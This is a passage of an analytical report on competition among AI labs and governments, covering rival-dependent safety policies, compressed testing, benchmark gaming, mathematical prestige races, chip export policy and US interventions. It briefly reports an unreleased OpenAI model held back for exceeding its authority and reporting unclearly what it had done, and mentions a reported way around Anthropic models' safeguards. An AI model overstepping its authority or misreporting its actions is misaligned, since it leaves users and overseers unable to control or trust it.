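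### Safety rules that depend on rivals

Several labs have published policies on which safeguards a model needs before release. Some let a lab relax its safeguards if its competitors have weaker ones. In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it might adjust its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised first to confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and remain more protective than the other developer.

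Anthropic's policy had contained a similar clause since October 2024. The reasoning behind both is that if a rival's model already helps people make weapons, a second such model adds little danger. But the company judging how much danger its model adds also wants to release it. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the rival limits how far it can lower its safeguards, though this limit is weak if the rival has hardly any.

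In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause training if its safeguards did not keep up with its models' abilities. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that it made little sense to stop by itself while competitors went ahead. The revised policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It still provides for a delay if Anthropic's leaders believe both that the company is ahead and that the risk of catastrophe is significant.

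None of these rules mentions a particular country, so a Chinese lab's release could trigger OpenAI's clause as easily as an American lab's. In practice, Anthropic's condition about being ahead depends mostly on American labs, since Chinese models generally trail by some months. An agreement among the leading American labs could remove much of the reason for such clauses, though an open-weight model from a lab outside the agreement could still trigger them.

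Competition has also shortened testing, according to press reports. The Washington Post reported in 2024 that OpenAI compressed GPT-4o's main safety tests into one week before launching the model ahead of Google's conference. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI gave some testers only days to examine new models, compared with about six months for GPT-4. The people it interviewed blamed competitive pressure. OpenAI said that automation had made its tests more efficient, and a shorter test can be as thorough as a longer one if more of it is automated. GPT-4o is the stronger case because the reports link its rushed testing to the date of a specific rival's event.

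Labs sometimes delay releases. 梁 (2026) reports in *你放假，AI在进化* that OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra shortly before its planned launch in October 2026. The model was much better at complex reasoning, but Saachi Jain, who runs OpenAI's safety systems, said it fell short on staying within its authority and on telling users clearly what it had done. DemandSphere initially treated the story as unconfirmed. OpenAI instead launched the cheaper GPT-6.1 Sol, a day before Google released Gemini 4 Argon.

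The delay shows that OpenAI will accept some competitive disadvantage when a model fails its tests. It is hard to judge how large that disadvantage was. According to 梁, Sol did nearly as well as Astra on coding and computer use at a fifth of the price, so OpenAI still had a product to sell. Some bank analysts thought the delay was good business, because an agent that exceeded its authority could have lost OpenAI the trust of large customers.

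### An experiment on falling behind

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* tested repeated choices under controlled conditions, which isn't possible with real labs. Pairs of people recruited online played rival technology companies. In each round, each player chose either safe development, which moved them one step forward, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and usually paid more. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round. The player who had gone furthest won a large prize, but a winner who had made unsafe choices might suffer a setback and lose everything.

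The researchers varied the maximum chance of a setback, which a player reached by choosing unsafe development every time. They analysed 2,888 decisions by 338 participants.

| Greatest chance of a setback | Participants | Share of unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 64% |
| 60% | 105 | 56% |
| 90% | 136 | 56% |

The researchers had predicted that people would play more safely at 90% than at 60%, and that their general attitude to risk would affect their choices. The data supported neither prediction. The researchers added the 10% group after seeing that behaviour did not match their original model.

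They then looked for other patterns, and the strongest was imitation. In a model that adds together the effects of the different factors, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just made one. For someone with an otherwise 50% chance of choosing unsafely, that means a chance of about 70%.

The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. In the most detailed model, being a full step behind instead of level raised a player's chance of choosing unsafe development from about 50% to 57%, but only when both players had played safely in the previous round. The effect was barely statistically significant, and it lost significance when the researchers left out players' first choices. In the simpler model, players who were ahead were slightly more likely to choose unsafe development, though not significantly so at the usual level.

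These patterns are associations, because each choice depended on everything earlier in the game. The players also risked only their own winnings, up to a few pounds, while a careless lab may endanger other people. Every player had a rival, so the experiment cannot show how much less risk people would take without one. It also did not vary who the rival was. Researchers could test whether people take more risks against a foreign competitor by telling some players that their rival was a foreign company and others that it was a domestic one.

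## Does prestige matter apart from money?

American labs sometimes hurry to be first with results that no customer can buy, which suggests that their leaders or researchers want the credit. But credit is also good for business, and the known costs of these contests are so small that even a purely commercial lab might have entered them.

### Recognition that pays

Suppose a piece of publicity would bring a lab customers, recruits and investment worth *M*, and its leaders would pay a further *P* for the recognition alone. They will pursue the publicity if *M* + *P* is greater than its cost, *C*. An outsider who sees them pursue it can be sure that they value the recognition itself (*P* > 0) only if *C* is greater than *M*.

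*M* may be large even for an obscure result. If news of a proof raised OpenAI's target valuation of $1.25 trillion by a thousandth of one percent, the gain would be $12.5 million. Scientific prestige may also bring users. In November 2026, OpenAI announced free ChatGPT access for up to 200,000 researchers (*Broadening access to AI for scientists*), some of whom may later persuade their universities to pay for it. In *Our new blog for science*, however, OpenAI says it does scientific work because faster discovery helps AGI benefit humanity.

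A test for prestige therefore needs cases where *M* is small, such as a rushed announcement of something customers cannot use, or where *C* is large, such as publicity that costs the lab business.

### Competing for votes

Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that began at the University of California, Berkeley, ranks models by popular vote. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and picks the better one. The site turns these votes into scores like those of chess players. If one model's score is *d* points higher than another's, the expected chance that it wins a vote between them is

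1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)).

On Chatbot Arena, a model with a 100-point lead over another wins about 64% of the time. Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, writes that people were using these scores to judge billions of dollars of investment. Labs can raise their scores without building more capable models, since voters may prefer a friendly or confident answer to a correct one. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warns that some models may be overfitted to the formats and subjects popular on the site.

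*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) examined about 2 million Chatbot Arena votes from January 2024 to April 2025, covering 243 models from 42 developers. It found that the site let a few favoured companies test several versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. Meta, Google and Amazon benefited most. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4.

Picking the best of many scores is like taking an exam ten times and reporting only the highest mark. In the researchers' simulation, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points. They also entered several versions of their own models on the real site and found that submitting even identical copies could give an advantage.

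The 100-point figure depends on how much the versions' scores vary. The best of ten draws from a bell curve is on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the figure implies a standard deviation of about 65 points. If some versions are better than others, part of the gain is real, because the lab can release the best one. If the scores differ only by luck, the gain should fade as the released model collects new votes.

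The companies also differed in how much they could learn from the site. The researchers estimate that Google and OpenAI each received roughly a fifth of all its data, while 83 open-weight models together received about 30%. When the researchers trained a small model on a mixture with 70% of its data from the site, the model's win rate on a related test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Labs with more of this data could therefore tune their models to the voters' tastes.

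In April 2025, Meta advertised that Llama 4 Maverick had come second on the leaderboard, but it had used an unreleased experimental version tuned for conversation. The downloadable version later came 32nd. Meta denied training its models on test questions, but Yann LeCun, its former chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times in January 2026 that the results "were fudged a little bit".

Meta gave Llama away, so a high rank brought it little direct revenue. This suggests a prestige motive, but Meta also wanted developers to build on its models and researchers to join the company. The episode damaged its reputation with both groups. That damage is weak evidence about Meta's motive, because the company probably did not expect anyone to notice.

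### The operator's reply and later changes

LMArena, the leaderboard's operator, now called Arena, promised improvements in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* but disputed some of the researchers' claims. It put open models at 40.9% of the leaderboard, not 8.8%. Much of the gap comes from whether open-weight models such as Llama count as open. LMArena also argued that it is not unfair for one company to submit more models for testing than another. That is true if every company can do so on the same terms, which the researchers doubted.

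After the Llama 4 episode, the operator tightened its rules on what developers may submit. It has also become a business that sells evaluations to AI companies, and investors valued it at $1.7 billion in January 2026. It now has a financial reason to please the labs it ranks, although those labs would gain little from a ranking that nobody trusted.

Labs can also inflate their scores on other benchmarks. Reiter (2025) describes a dispute over SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix faults in real software. A researcher, Alejandro Cuadron, got a much lower score for OpenAI's o1 than OpenAI had reported. Reiter concludes that OpenAI had changed the test setup in a way that might be defensible but made comparisons with other models meaningless. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI said in February 2026 that the benchmark had lost its value, partly because models had seen some of the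 problems in training. Gaming a single benchmark is less useful when an index combines many, but labs still have a commercial reason to try because buyers look at these scores.

### The Olympiad announcement

AI labs have treated the International Mathematical Olympiad, an annual contest for school students, as a test of reasoning. On 19 July 2025, the day of the closing ceremony, OpenAI announced that an experimental model had solved five of the six problems. Three former medallists working with the company gave the model 35 points out of 42, the threshold for a gold medal. Google DeepMind's model earned the same score from the Olympiad's graders, but Google did not announce it until 21 July.

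Hassabis wrote on X that the Olympiad's board had asked labs to wait until experts had checked the results and the students had received their acclaim. Noam Brown of OpenAI said an organiser had asked the company only to wait until the ceremony was over, and that the company had done so. Harmonic, a start-up that also entered a model, said the board wanted companies to hold their results until 28 July, and waited until then. Google got permission to publish a week before that date, most likely because of OpenAI's announcement.

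OpenAI said it would not release a model with this level of mathematical ability for several months, so waiting nine more days to announce the result would have lost it the credit for being first but no sales of that model. This is some of the best evidence for a prestige motive. But the headlines also had commercial value, because OpenAI launched GPT-5 less than three weeks later and Meta was trying to hire OpenAI's researchers at the time.

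### The proofs of autumn 2026

A year later, labs were competing over unsolved problems. In August 2026, Anthropic published a result about the zeta function, the subject of the Riemann hypothesis. Anthropic says Jarred Sumner, an employee who is not a mathematician, told an unreleased version of Claude to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis. Claude's first 650 ideas failed. On a second attempt, it coordinated about 60 copies of itself for a day and a half. It improved a known bound but did not prove the hypothesis.

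*OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (Mills, 2026) reports that the next contest began when OpenAI's researchers heard a rumour that someone had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems, which carry $1 million prizes. On 1 September they set a new internal model to work on the remaining problems. A week later, OpenAI announced a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down in finite time. *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (Quanta Magazine, 2026) called the result "massive".

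Altman said the rumours were about Anthropic's models and added, "We were curious if ours could do it too." A rival's supposed success therefore prompted the research as well as the announcement. Curiosity can explain why OpenAI tried the problem, but not why it needed to publish within a week. OpenAI could have lost the credit by waiting, because Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, a researcher at Anthropic, had been working on closely related questions.

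Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI had followed a direction it learned of from their work, some of which they had done with OpenAI's coding tool. OpenAI denied looking at their data, and Altman said the two approaches appeared different. But the company could not rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products had helped improve its models. Howlett reports in *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* that rumours about the proof's origins were circulating among mathematicians before the announcement.

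This publicity may have lost OpenAI some business, because scientists might hesitate to use its tools on unpublished work. Voss (2026) reports in *AI Ethics Row Over OpenAI's Navier-Stokes Proof* that 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, signed a letter on 11 September criticising AI labs for putting competitive speed ahead of checking and attribution. OpenAI might not have foreseen the possible loss of business or the criticism when it started, but it knew about both when it published its next results.

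On 6 October, OpenAI released papers on 372 open problems, solving 63% of them in full. The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’* (2026) reported that mathematicians' reactions ranged from delight to alarm. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that he knew of no direct practical use for any of the results, though he expected some to follow once people understood the ideas. So the theorems themselves had no ready market, but the papers advertised what OpenAI's models could do.

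*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of the results. A lab that cared most about mathematicians' respect would probably have revealed more of its methods, whereas keeping them secret could help protect a commercial lead.

### Two refutations on one day

Two computer scientists proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis in 1999. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of finding out whether some setting of *n* on-off switches satisfies a long list of conditions. Trying every setting takes up to 2^*n* attempts. Roughly, the hypothesis is that the time any algorithm needs must still grow exponentially with *n*. OpenAI and Anthropic both refuted it, and Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) gives the dates.

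| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Model found a faster algorithm | 16 October 2026 | 16 October 2026 |
| Company announced the result | 26 October 2026 | 26 October 2026 |
| Days between | 10 | 10 |

The faster algorithm currently has no commercial use. *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture* (Voss, 2026) reports that Anthropic's version beats trying every setting only when there are more than 10^10,000 switches. The observable universe contains about 10^80 atoms.

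The matching announcements could mean that one lab learned of the other's plans and hurried, that the two agreed on a date, or that they chose it independently. We can't tell which from the dates alone. Both labs already had computer-checked proofs, which take time to prepare, so a rival's plans could probably have moved either announcement by only a few days. OpenAI may have been more rushed at the end. Its manuscript was dated 25 October, and its computer-checked proof covered a slightly slower algorithm than the one in the paper, though the slower algorithm still refutes the hypothesis.

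OpenAI did not publish as soon as it could, though. Its first version was unreadable, and a team spent the ten days rewriting it. The company also recruited an outside expert, who brought in the two researchers who proposed the hypothesis to help examine the result. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* describes this as a response to feedback from academics. The company risked losing priority in order to win specialists' approval, which is also a kind of prestige. But those specialists are also potential customers, as are the 200,000 researchers to whom it offered free access three weeks later.

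### Personal rivalry and national pride

Documents offer only limited support for the idea that leaders race because they want to outshine one another. In OpenAI's founding emails, the founders worried about the power Hassabis might gain from AGI, not about his fame. Buckmaster's account of the Navier–Stokes dispute would be more direct evidence, if true. He alleges that Sébastien Bubeck, an OpenAI researcher, pushed to remove Alpöge as an author because Alpöge works for Anthropic. OpenAI has denied the allegations surrounding the proof.

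Researchers may want credit even when their employer cares only about money. A lab that lets them work on famous problems and publish the answers rewards them partly with recognition, which may help keep them from leaving. In that case the company's motive is commercial, but the policy works because its researchers want prestige.

National pride explains little about these contests. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are all American companies, so the United States would have got the credit whichever of them came first.

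### What the firsts cost

The table gives rough computing costs for four of the results. The Anthropic figures assume $50 per million output tokens, Anthropic's list price for Claude Fable 5.1. They leave out input tokens and staff time, and the unreleased models that produced the results may cost more to run.

| Result | Approximate cost | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's zeta-function result | $1,550 | 31 million output tokens |
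| OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof | "Millions of dollars" | OpenAI's own statement; about 10,000 agents |
| OpenAI's 372 papers | $0.4–4 million | $100–1,000 for each of about 4,000 problems attempted |
| Anthropic's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis | $700 | 14 million output tokens |

The cost estimate for the 372 papers takes Leech and colleagues' very rough estimate for each solved problem and applies it to the problems that OpenAI's model failed to solve as well. OpenAI expects to burn $45 billion in cash in 2026, or about $5 million an hour, so even at the top of the range the papers cost less than one hour's cash burn. OpenAI also said it would not claim the $1 million prize for its Navier–Stokes proof, but the sum is too small for this to be strong evidence about its motives.

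None of these costs is high enough to establish a prestige motive when *C* is compared with *M*, because a small gain in sales or valuation would repay it. The timing of the Olympiad announcement is better evidence, since OpenAI hurried when it had no product to sell. But hurrying to announce an existing model is different from building the next one sooner.

Prestige could have a larger effect if it influenced what labs train their models to do. A lab that wanted to solve famous problems might spend far more on improving mathematical ability than it spent on any of these proofs. But the same skills help models write software and do AI research, so even a full account of the training budget might not show how much of the spending was for recognition and how much was for revenue.

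## How do the US, EU and UK governments describe and shape the competition?

The American government describes AI as a race that the United States must win, above all against China. The EU and the UK write more about keeping up and depending less on foreign suppliers. All three governments want companies to build faster. But in 2026 American officials forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, persuaded OpenAI to limit a launch, and reportedly asked both labs to pause a line of research.

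### What counts as winning

The table compares the main strategy documents.

| Strategy | Stated goal | Rival | Measure of success | Money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US AI Action Plan, July 2025 | Global dominance in AI | China, and unnamed "global competitors" | The largest AI ecosystem, with allies building on American technology | No budget of its own |
| EU AI Continent Action Plan, April 2025 | Becoming a global leader in AI | No single rival | More computing power, including at least three times the data-centre capacity within five to seven years | A €200 billion investment plan, with €20 billion for up to five "gigafactories" |
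| EU Apply AI Strategy, October 2025 | Wider use of AI, and less dependence on foreign technology | Foreign suppliers in general | The share of firms using AI, which was 13.5% in 2024 | About €1 billion, mostly from existing programmes |
| UK AI Opportunities Action Plan, January 2025 | Making AI as well as using it | The US and China, as countries to keep up with | Twenty times the public AI computing by 2030, more use of AI, British "national champions" | £2 billion, allocated in June 2025 |

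Three of President Trump's advisers write in the White House's AI plan, *Winning the Race* (2025), that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain economic and military benefits. They compare the contest to the space race, in which prestige mattered a great deal. But the plan contains over 90 measures, by the law firm Katten's count, and most have practical aims.

In the *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025, archived by AGORA), the White House calls for the armed forces to adopt AI "aggressively" to preserve America's military preeminence. It also calls for priority access to private computing power in a national emergency.

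Other measures aim at market share. The White House's online summary of *America's AI Action Plan* says the government wants other countries to adopt American models, chips and standards. David Sacks, one of the plan's three signatories, has described winning as most of the world using American technology.

The plan also identifies slow adoption, rather than a shortage of models, as the main bottleneck in the United States. If that is right, the country could gain more by helping hospitals use existing models than by getting the next model a month sooner.

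European leaders also speak of an AI race. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, said in February 2025 that it was "far from being over". But the Commission's strategies are largely about independence. In its Apply AI Strategy, the Commission warns that others could exploit Europe's reliance on foreign AI infrastructure and software, and proposes a Frontier AI Initiative to bring together European companies and researchers.

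The EU cannot expect to outspend the American companies. Its €20 billion for gigafactories is less than two weeks of the combined 2026 capital expenditure of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta. Each gigafactory would also need about 100,000 advanced chips, most of them probably American. According to Axios' *The 3 big conflicts in AI race against China*, the European Parliament agreed in May 2026 to weaken and delay the EU's AI rules, partly because Europe wanted access to the most advanced models.

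The British plan aims for both independence and economic growth. Matt Clifford, the technology investor who wrote it for the government, recommended a public unit to give the country a stake in frontier AI. Ministers accepted all 50 of his recommendations. But in September 2025 they welcomed £31 billion of planned investment from American technology companies, which will bring computing power to Britain without making it independent of American suppliers.

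### Selling chips to China

American policy has moved between keeping the best US chips from China and letting Nvidia sell as many there as possible before Chinese companies can replace them. The first approach makes sense if winning the AI race means military superiority, and the second if it means market share.

| Date | Change | Official reason |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | President Biden's administration restricts sales of advanced AI chips and chip-making equipment | China could use them for its military, weapons of mass destruction and surveillance |
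| October 2023 | It closes a loophole for slightly weaker chips | The same |
| January 2025 | It proposes limits on chip sales to most of the world, known as the AI Diffusion Rule | Keep advanced AI in trusted countries and stop smuggling |
| April 2025 | President Trump's administration requires licences for Nvidia's H20, a chip designed to comply with the earlier rules | The chips could end up in a Chinese supercomputer |
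| May 2025 | It abandons the Diffusion Rule | The rule would stifle innovation and offend friendly countries |
| July and August 2025 | It agrees to license the H20, in return for 15% of the revenue | Keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology |
| December 2025 and January 2026 | It allows sales of the much stronger H200 to approved customers, and takes 25% | Support American jobs and benefit taxpayers |

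The 2022 controls are strong evidence of a geopolitical motive, because the government adopted them at Nvidia's expense. They also came several weeks before ChatGPT's release, so officials were not responding to the commercial boom that followed.

The Trump administration's motives are harder to identify. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in July 2025 that the aim was to sell China enough that its developers get "addicted" to American technology. On this theory, each chip that Nvidia sells takes business from Huawei and makes Chinese software harder to move to Huawei's chips. But Lutnick also linked the H20 decision to negotiations over China's exports of rare-earth magnets, so the decision may have been partly a concession in those talks.

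The government's 25% cut of the revenue is hard to explain as a way to protect either security or market share. If the chips would strengthen China's army, the payment does not make them safer. If the aim is to keep customers away from Huawei, the fee makes Nvidia's chips less competitive or less profitable. It makes more sense as a way to raise money, or to show voters that the country gets something in return.

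The January 2026 rule still addressed security by requiring independent testing of the chips and capping sales to China at half the volume sold to American customers. However, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated that the H200 was nearly six times as powerful as the H20, which the same administration had blocked for security reasons nine months earlier. The administration would probably not have approved H200 sales if its main fear had been that China would reach powerful AI first.

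### When security slows the labs

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in February 2026 was more about control than speed. When Anthropic refused to permit every lawful use of its models, officials threatened to declare it a supply-chain risk and to compel its cooperation under the 1950 Defense Production Act. Amodei called the threats contradictory because the first treated Claude as a danger and the second treated it as essential. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk in early March, which also prohibited defence contractors from using Claude in government work.

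The Pentagon gave up some of the best models available when it excluded Anthropic, which is hard to reconcile with wanting the most capable military AI above all else. Officials did not want a supplier to decide how they could use AI, and they had an alternative supplier. According to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, OpenAI signed its own contract for classified work a day after the government acted against Anthropic.

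The next intervention followed Anthropic's announcement in April that its Mythos model was unusually good at finding weaknesses in software. The Treasury secretary and the head of the Federal Reserve warned bank executives about the model, and officials drafted an order that would give the government early access to such systems. Trump called off the order on 21 May, hours before the signing ceremony. He said that America was leading China and that he did not want to "get in the way of that lead" (Binkley and O'Brien, 2026, *Trump says he's calling off widely anticipated order to rein in AI*).

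Twelve days later, Trump signed a similar order. According to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), the government would get up to 30 days, instead of up to 90, with a model before the developer released it to other trusted partners. Some industry officials had wanted 14 days. The other notable change gave the commerce secretary a role.

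Trump's worry about China may have been sincere. That month, Axios reported that the Commerce Department put a leading Chinese model about eight months behind the American frontier. A 90-day wait would have used up more than a third of that lead, and a 30-day wait about an eighth. But this calculation applies only to released products. A lab could keep using a new model in its own research while the government examined it, so the wait would not necessarily slow work on the next model.

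The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), is formally voluntary. It lists "global AI dominance" among its aims and states that it creates no licensing requirement. But it lets the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which specialises in electronic spying and code-breaking, decide which models are powerful enough to be covered.

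On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department barred all foreigners from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said that the ban covered its own foreign employees and that it could comply only by disabling the models for everyone. The risk intelligence company RANE (2026) writes that Amazon reportedly told the government about a way around the models' safeguards, which raised fears of Chinese access. Anthropic replied that the technique had revealed only minor flaws, which other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find.

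Some observers suspected that officials were punishing Anthropic. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* includes a comment that the administration was probably not "seriously spooked" and was continuing its feud. Kahn quotes Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser, who could not tell whether the motive was hostility to Anthropic or extreme concern about security. Ball found it absurd that an administration willing to sell advanced chips to China would stop British people from using American models. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before its launch.

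OpenAI's case makes punishment less convincing as a full explanation, because the company had no comparable feud with the administration. On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners. Officials cleared a broad launch 12 days later, according to the Center for American Progress. Still, OpenAI only had to delay a launch, while Anthropic lost products that customers were already using. Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the government lifted its restrictions on Anthropic after 18 days.

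Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warns that these interventions threatened to slow American innovation and help Chinese companies sell competing models abroad. The administration accepted that risk, so winning the race was not always its first priority. The ban also gave European and British officials a practical reason to want domestic suppliers, because it showed that the US government could cut off their access overnight.

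### The NSA and code-breaking research

After the June restrictions on who could use finished models, the US government reportedly sought to limit research as well. While testing unreleased models in 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The New York Times reported on 3 December that the NSA had asked both labs to stop such work and confine any further research to a small team coordinating with the agency (Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*).

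VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, gives a similar account but writes that it is unclear whether all the labs complied. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China could steal the work and use it to break encryption. Here rivalry with China was a reason to slow down, since a stolen discovery may help the rival as much as the discoverer. VandeHei adds that the NSA occasionally slows unreleased models and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them.

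These claims come mostly from unnamed people, and the NSA disputes the reports of a requested pause (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). Anthropic and OpenAI did not mention a pause in their joint statement (Anthropic, 2026). They said that they had consulted the government closely on what to disclose and when, and that "American labs are not the only research labs". Ma (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* that the companies also restricted access to their cryptographic research.

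Even if the reports are accurate, the NSA asked for a pause in only one sensitive field, and the labs could continue to improve their models' general abilities. Pausing was also risky because, if Chinese researchers were close to the same discoveries, American labs would lose time they could have used to find the weaknesses and warn the public.

### What officials say away from the podium

Later accounts from several former Biden officials support the idea that fear of China was sincere. The Stanford researcher Graham Webster interviewed former officials for Wired in 2025 and found that several of those behind the chip controls believed AI was nearing the point where it could give a country major military and economic advantages. Some thought that AGI or self-improving AI might be close, and they did not want China to get there first.

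Ben Buchanan, Biden's former adviser on AI, gave a similar explanation on a New York Times podcast in March 2025. He expected AGI to bring large economic, military and intelligence advantages, and considered American leadership fundamental to national security.

The former officials' accounts match what they said and did at the time, though they gave these accounts after AI had become far more important and have reasons to present their decisions as farsighted. In September 2022, Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said that staying a couple of generations ahead in advanced chips was no longer enough and that America needed "as large of a lead as possible". The government imposed the first chip controls three weeks later.

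There is less evidence about what Trump's officials believe in private. Serena Booth, a computer scientist who used to advise a Senate committee, told Binkley and O'Brien that competing factions were behind the public reversals over the May order. If she is right, the administration may not have a single motive, because its policy on any given day could depend on which faction had the president's attention.

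### Is the race an excuse for deregulation?

*Mutually Assured Deregulation*, by the law professor Gilad Abiri, argues that politicians and companies use the race to resist safety rules. Their case rests on what Abiri calls the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that every month of extra speed does more for national security than oversight could. This belief assumes that a lead gained through deregulation would last, that rules slow innovation substantially, and that the extra speed would make the country safer overall.

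Abiri rejects all three premises. He notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese models fell from 9% to 2% in 13 months, and infers that any lead gained by cutting rules would soon disappear. He also argues that clear rules can attract investment, and that deregulation would make it easier for adversaries to obtain dangerous capabilities.

The evidence for the first two points is limited. The estimate of a shrinking gap relies on votes on Chatbot Arena, an imperfect measure of capability. Abiri acknowledges that much of the research on regulation and innovation concerns environmental rules. A lab that had to postpone a release might lose more than a carmaker that had to install a cleaner engine.

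Even if the premises are false, officials may believe them. Abiri argues that they are popular because companies want freedom from oversight and politicians want simple stories. That shows who benefits from the argument, but not whether they believe it.

The American government's choices provide better evidence that race language serves other purposes. In a plan with "race" in its title, the White House tells its standards agency to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its guidance on AI risk. These changes would do little to help American labs beat Chinese ones. The administration also relaxed the chip controls, which directly hinder Chinese labs, while arguing that state AI laws endangered the American lead. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court. The Senate had already voted 99 to 1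 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill.

Those who argue that officials believe in the race can point to a coherent case for its strong, winner-take-all version, which *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* sets out. Supporters of this version think a country whose lead kept growing through recursive self-improvement could develop weapons and missile defences good enough to disarm even nuclear-armed rivals. Someone who believes this could reasonably treat a few months' delay as a threat to their country.

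However, not every official who talks of dominance expects a rapid take-off to AGI. In August 2025, a few weeks after he signed the Action Plan, Sacks wrote that predictions of one had been wrong and that the leading models were performing at similar levels. On that view, the United States is in an ordinary contest for customers and influence. Sacks could sincerely want to win such a contest, but it would not justify giving up safety rules to gain a few months.

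A sincere fear of China does not have to lead to deregulation. Biden's officials feared a Chinese lead and restricted China's access to chips, but they also imposed light regulation on American labs. In October 2023, they ordered developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. Trump revoked that order in the name of American leadership, then intervened more forcefully than Biden had.

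Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* instead attributes the combination to Trump's preference for broad executive discretion over ordinary rules. This fits the events of 2026 better than either a consistent wish to win or a consistent dislike of regulation, because the administration opposed general requirements but blocked or delayed particular models when officials became worried. The Center for American Progress, on the left, and the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), on the right, both describe the result as licensing in practice.

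The government finalised its framework for early access in August but did not publish it. With a published standard, a lab could have planned the extra testing needed to meet it and expected its American competitors to do the same. When officials decide case by case and in secret, a lab cannot know how much caution is enough or whether its rivals must take the same care.

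## Is China pursuing the same goal, and is it close enough to set the pace?

The Chinese government's published plans are mainly about using AI throughout the economy, while the heads of several Chinese labs say they want to build AGI. When the US government tested two of the labs' best models in 2026, they were roughly six to eight months behind American ones. American labs trail one another by much less, so an American lab that delays a model on its own usually has more to fear from an American competitor than from a Chinese one.

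### What the Chinese state asks for

| Document | Main aims | General or superhuman AI |
|---|---|---|
| New Generation AI Development Plan, July 2017 | Becoming the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, with an industry worth over 1 trillion yuan (about $140 billion) a year | One item in a list of basic research topics |
| Global AI Governance Action Plan, July 2025 | International cooperation, shared safety standards, help for developing countries | Not a stated goal |
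| "AI Plus" initiative, August 2025 | Over 70% uptake of AI agents and smart devices by 2027, and over 90% by 2030 | Not mentioned |
| 15th Five-Year Plan, March 2026 | AI across the economy, and less dependence on foreign technology | A path to "explore" |

China's State Council opens *A New Generation of Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017) by calling for a Chinese "first-mover advantage" in AI. This is the language of a race, and the plan also covers military uses, but its numerical targets are for the size of the AI industry. ChinAI Archive's *The Plan* lists output targets of 150 billion yuan for 2020 and 400 billion for 2025, and Caixin Global's *China Outlines Ambitions to Become World Leader in AI by 2025* (2017) reports a target of one trillion yuan for 2030.

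AI Plus is China's most detailed national plan for AI. According to Transformer, its most urgent aims are to boost the economy and cope with an ageing, shrinking population. Ministries could meet its adoption targets with existing models, so the initiative gives them little reason to care who builds the next frontier model.

The governance plan is weaker evidence about China's aims, because it is a diplomatic text. China published it three days after the White House published its action plan. Alvin Graylin, a technology executive with long experience in China, notes in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* that China's plan doesn't mention the United States. The cooperation it proposes would also help Chinese companies find users in developing countries.

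The five-year plan comes closest to naming AGI as a goal. It says that China will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", which Transformer reads as a sign that the government hasn't committed to any approach. The Chinese term, 通用人工智能, can also mean general-purpose AI, so an official who uses it may mean a versatile chatbot. The Communist Party's Politburo used the same term in April 2023, when it said that China should attach importance to developing such AI.

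A secret programme would not appear in these documents. Their focus on adoption and market share also looks less distinctive because the American Action Plan is largely about the same things. The two countries differ more in what their companies spend.

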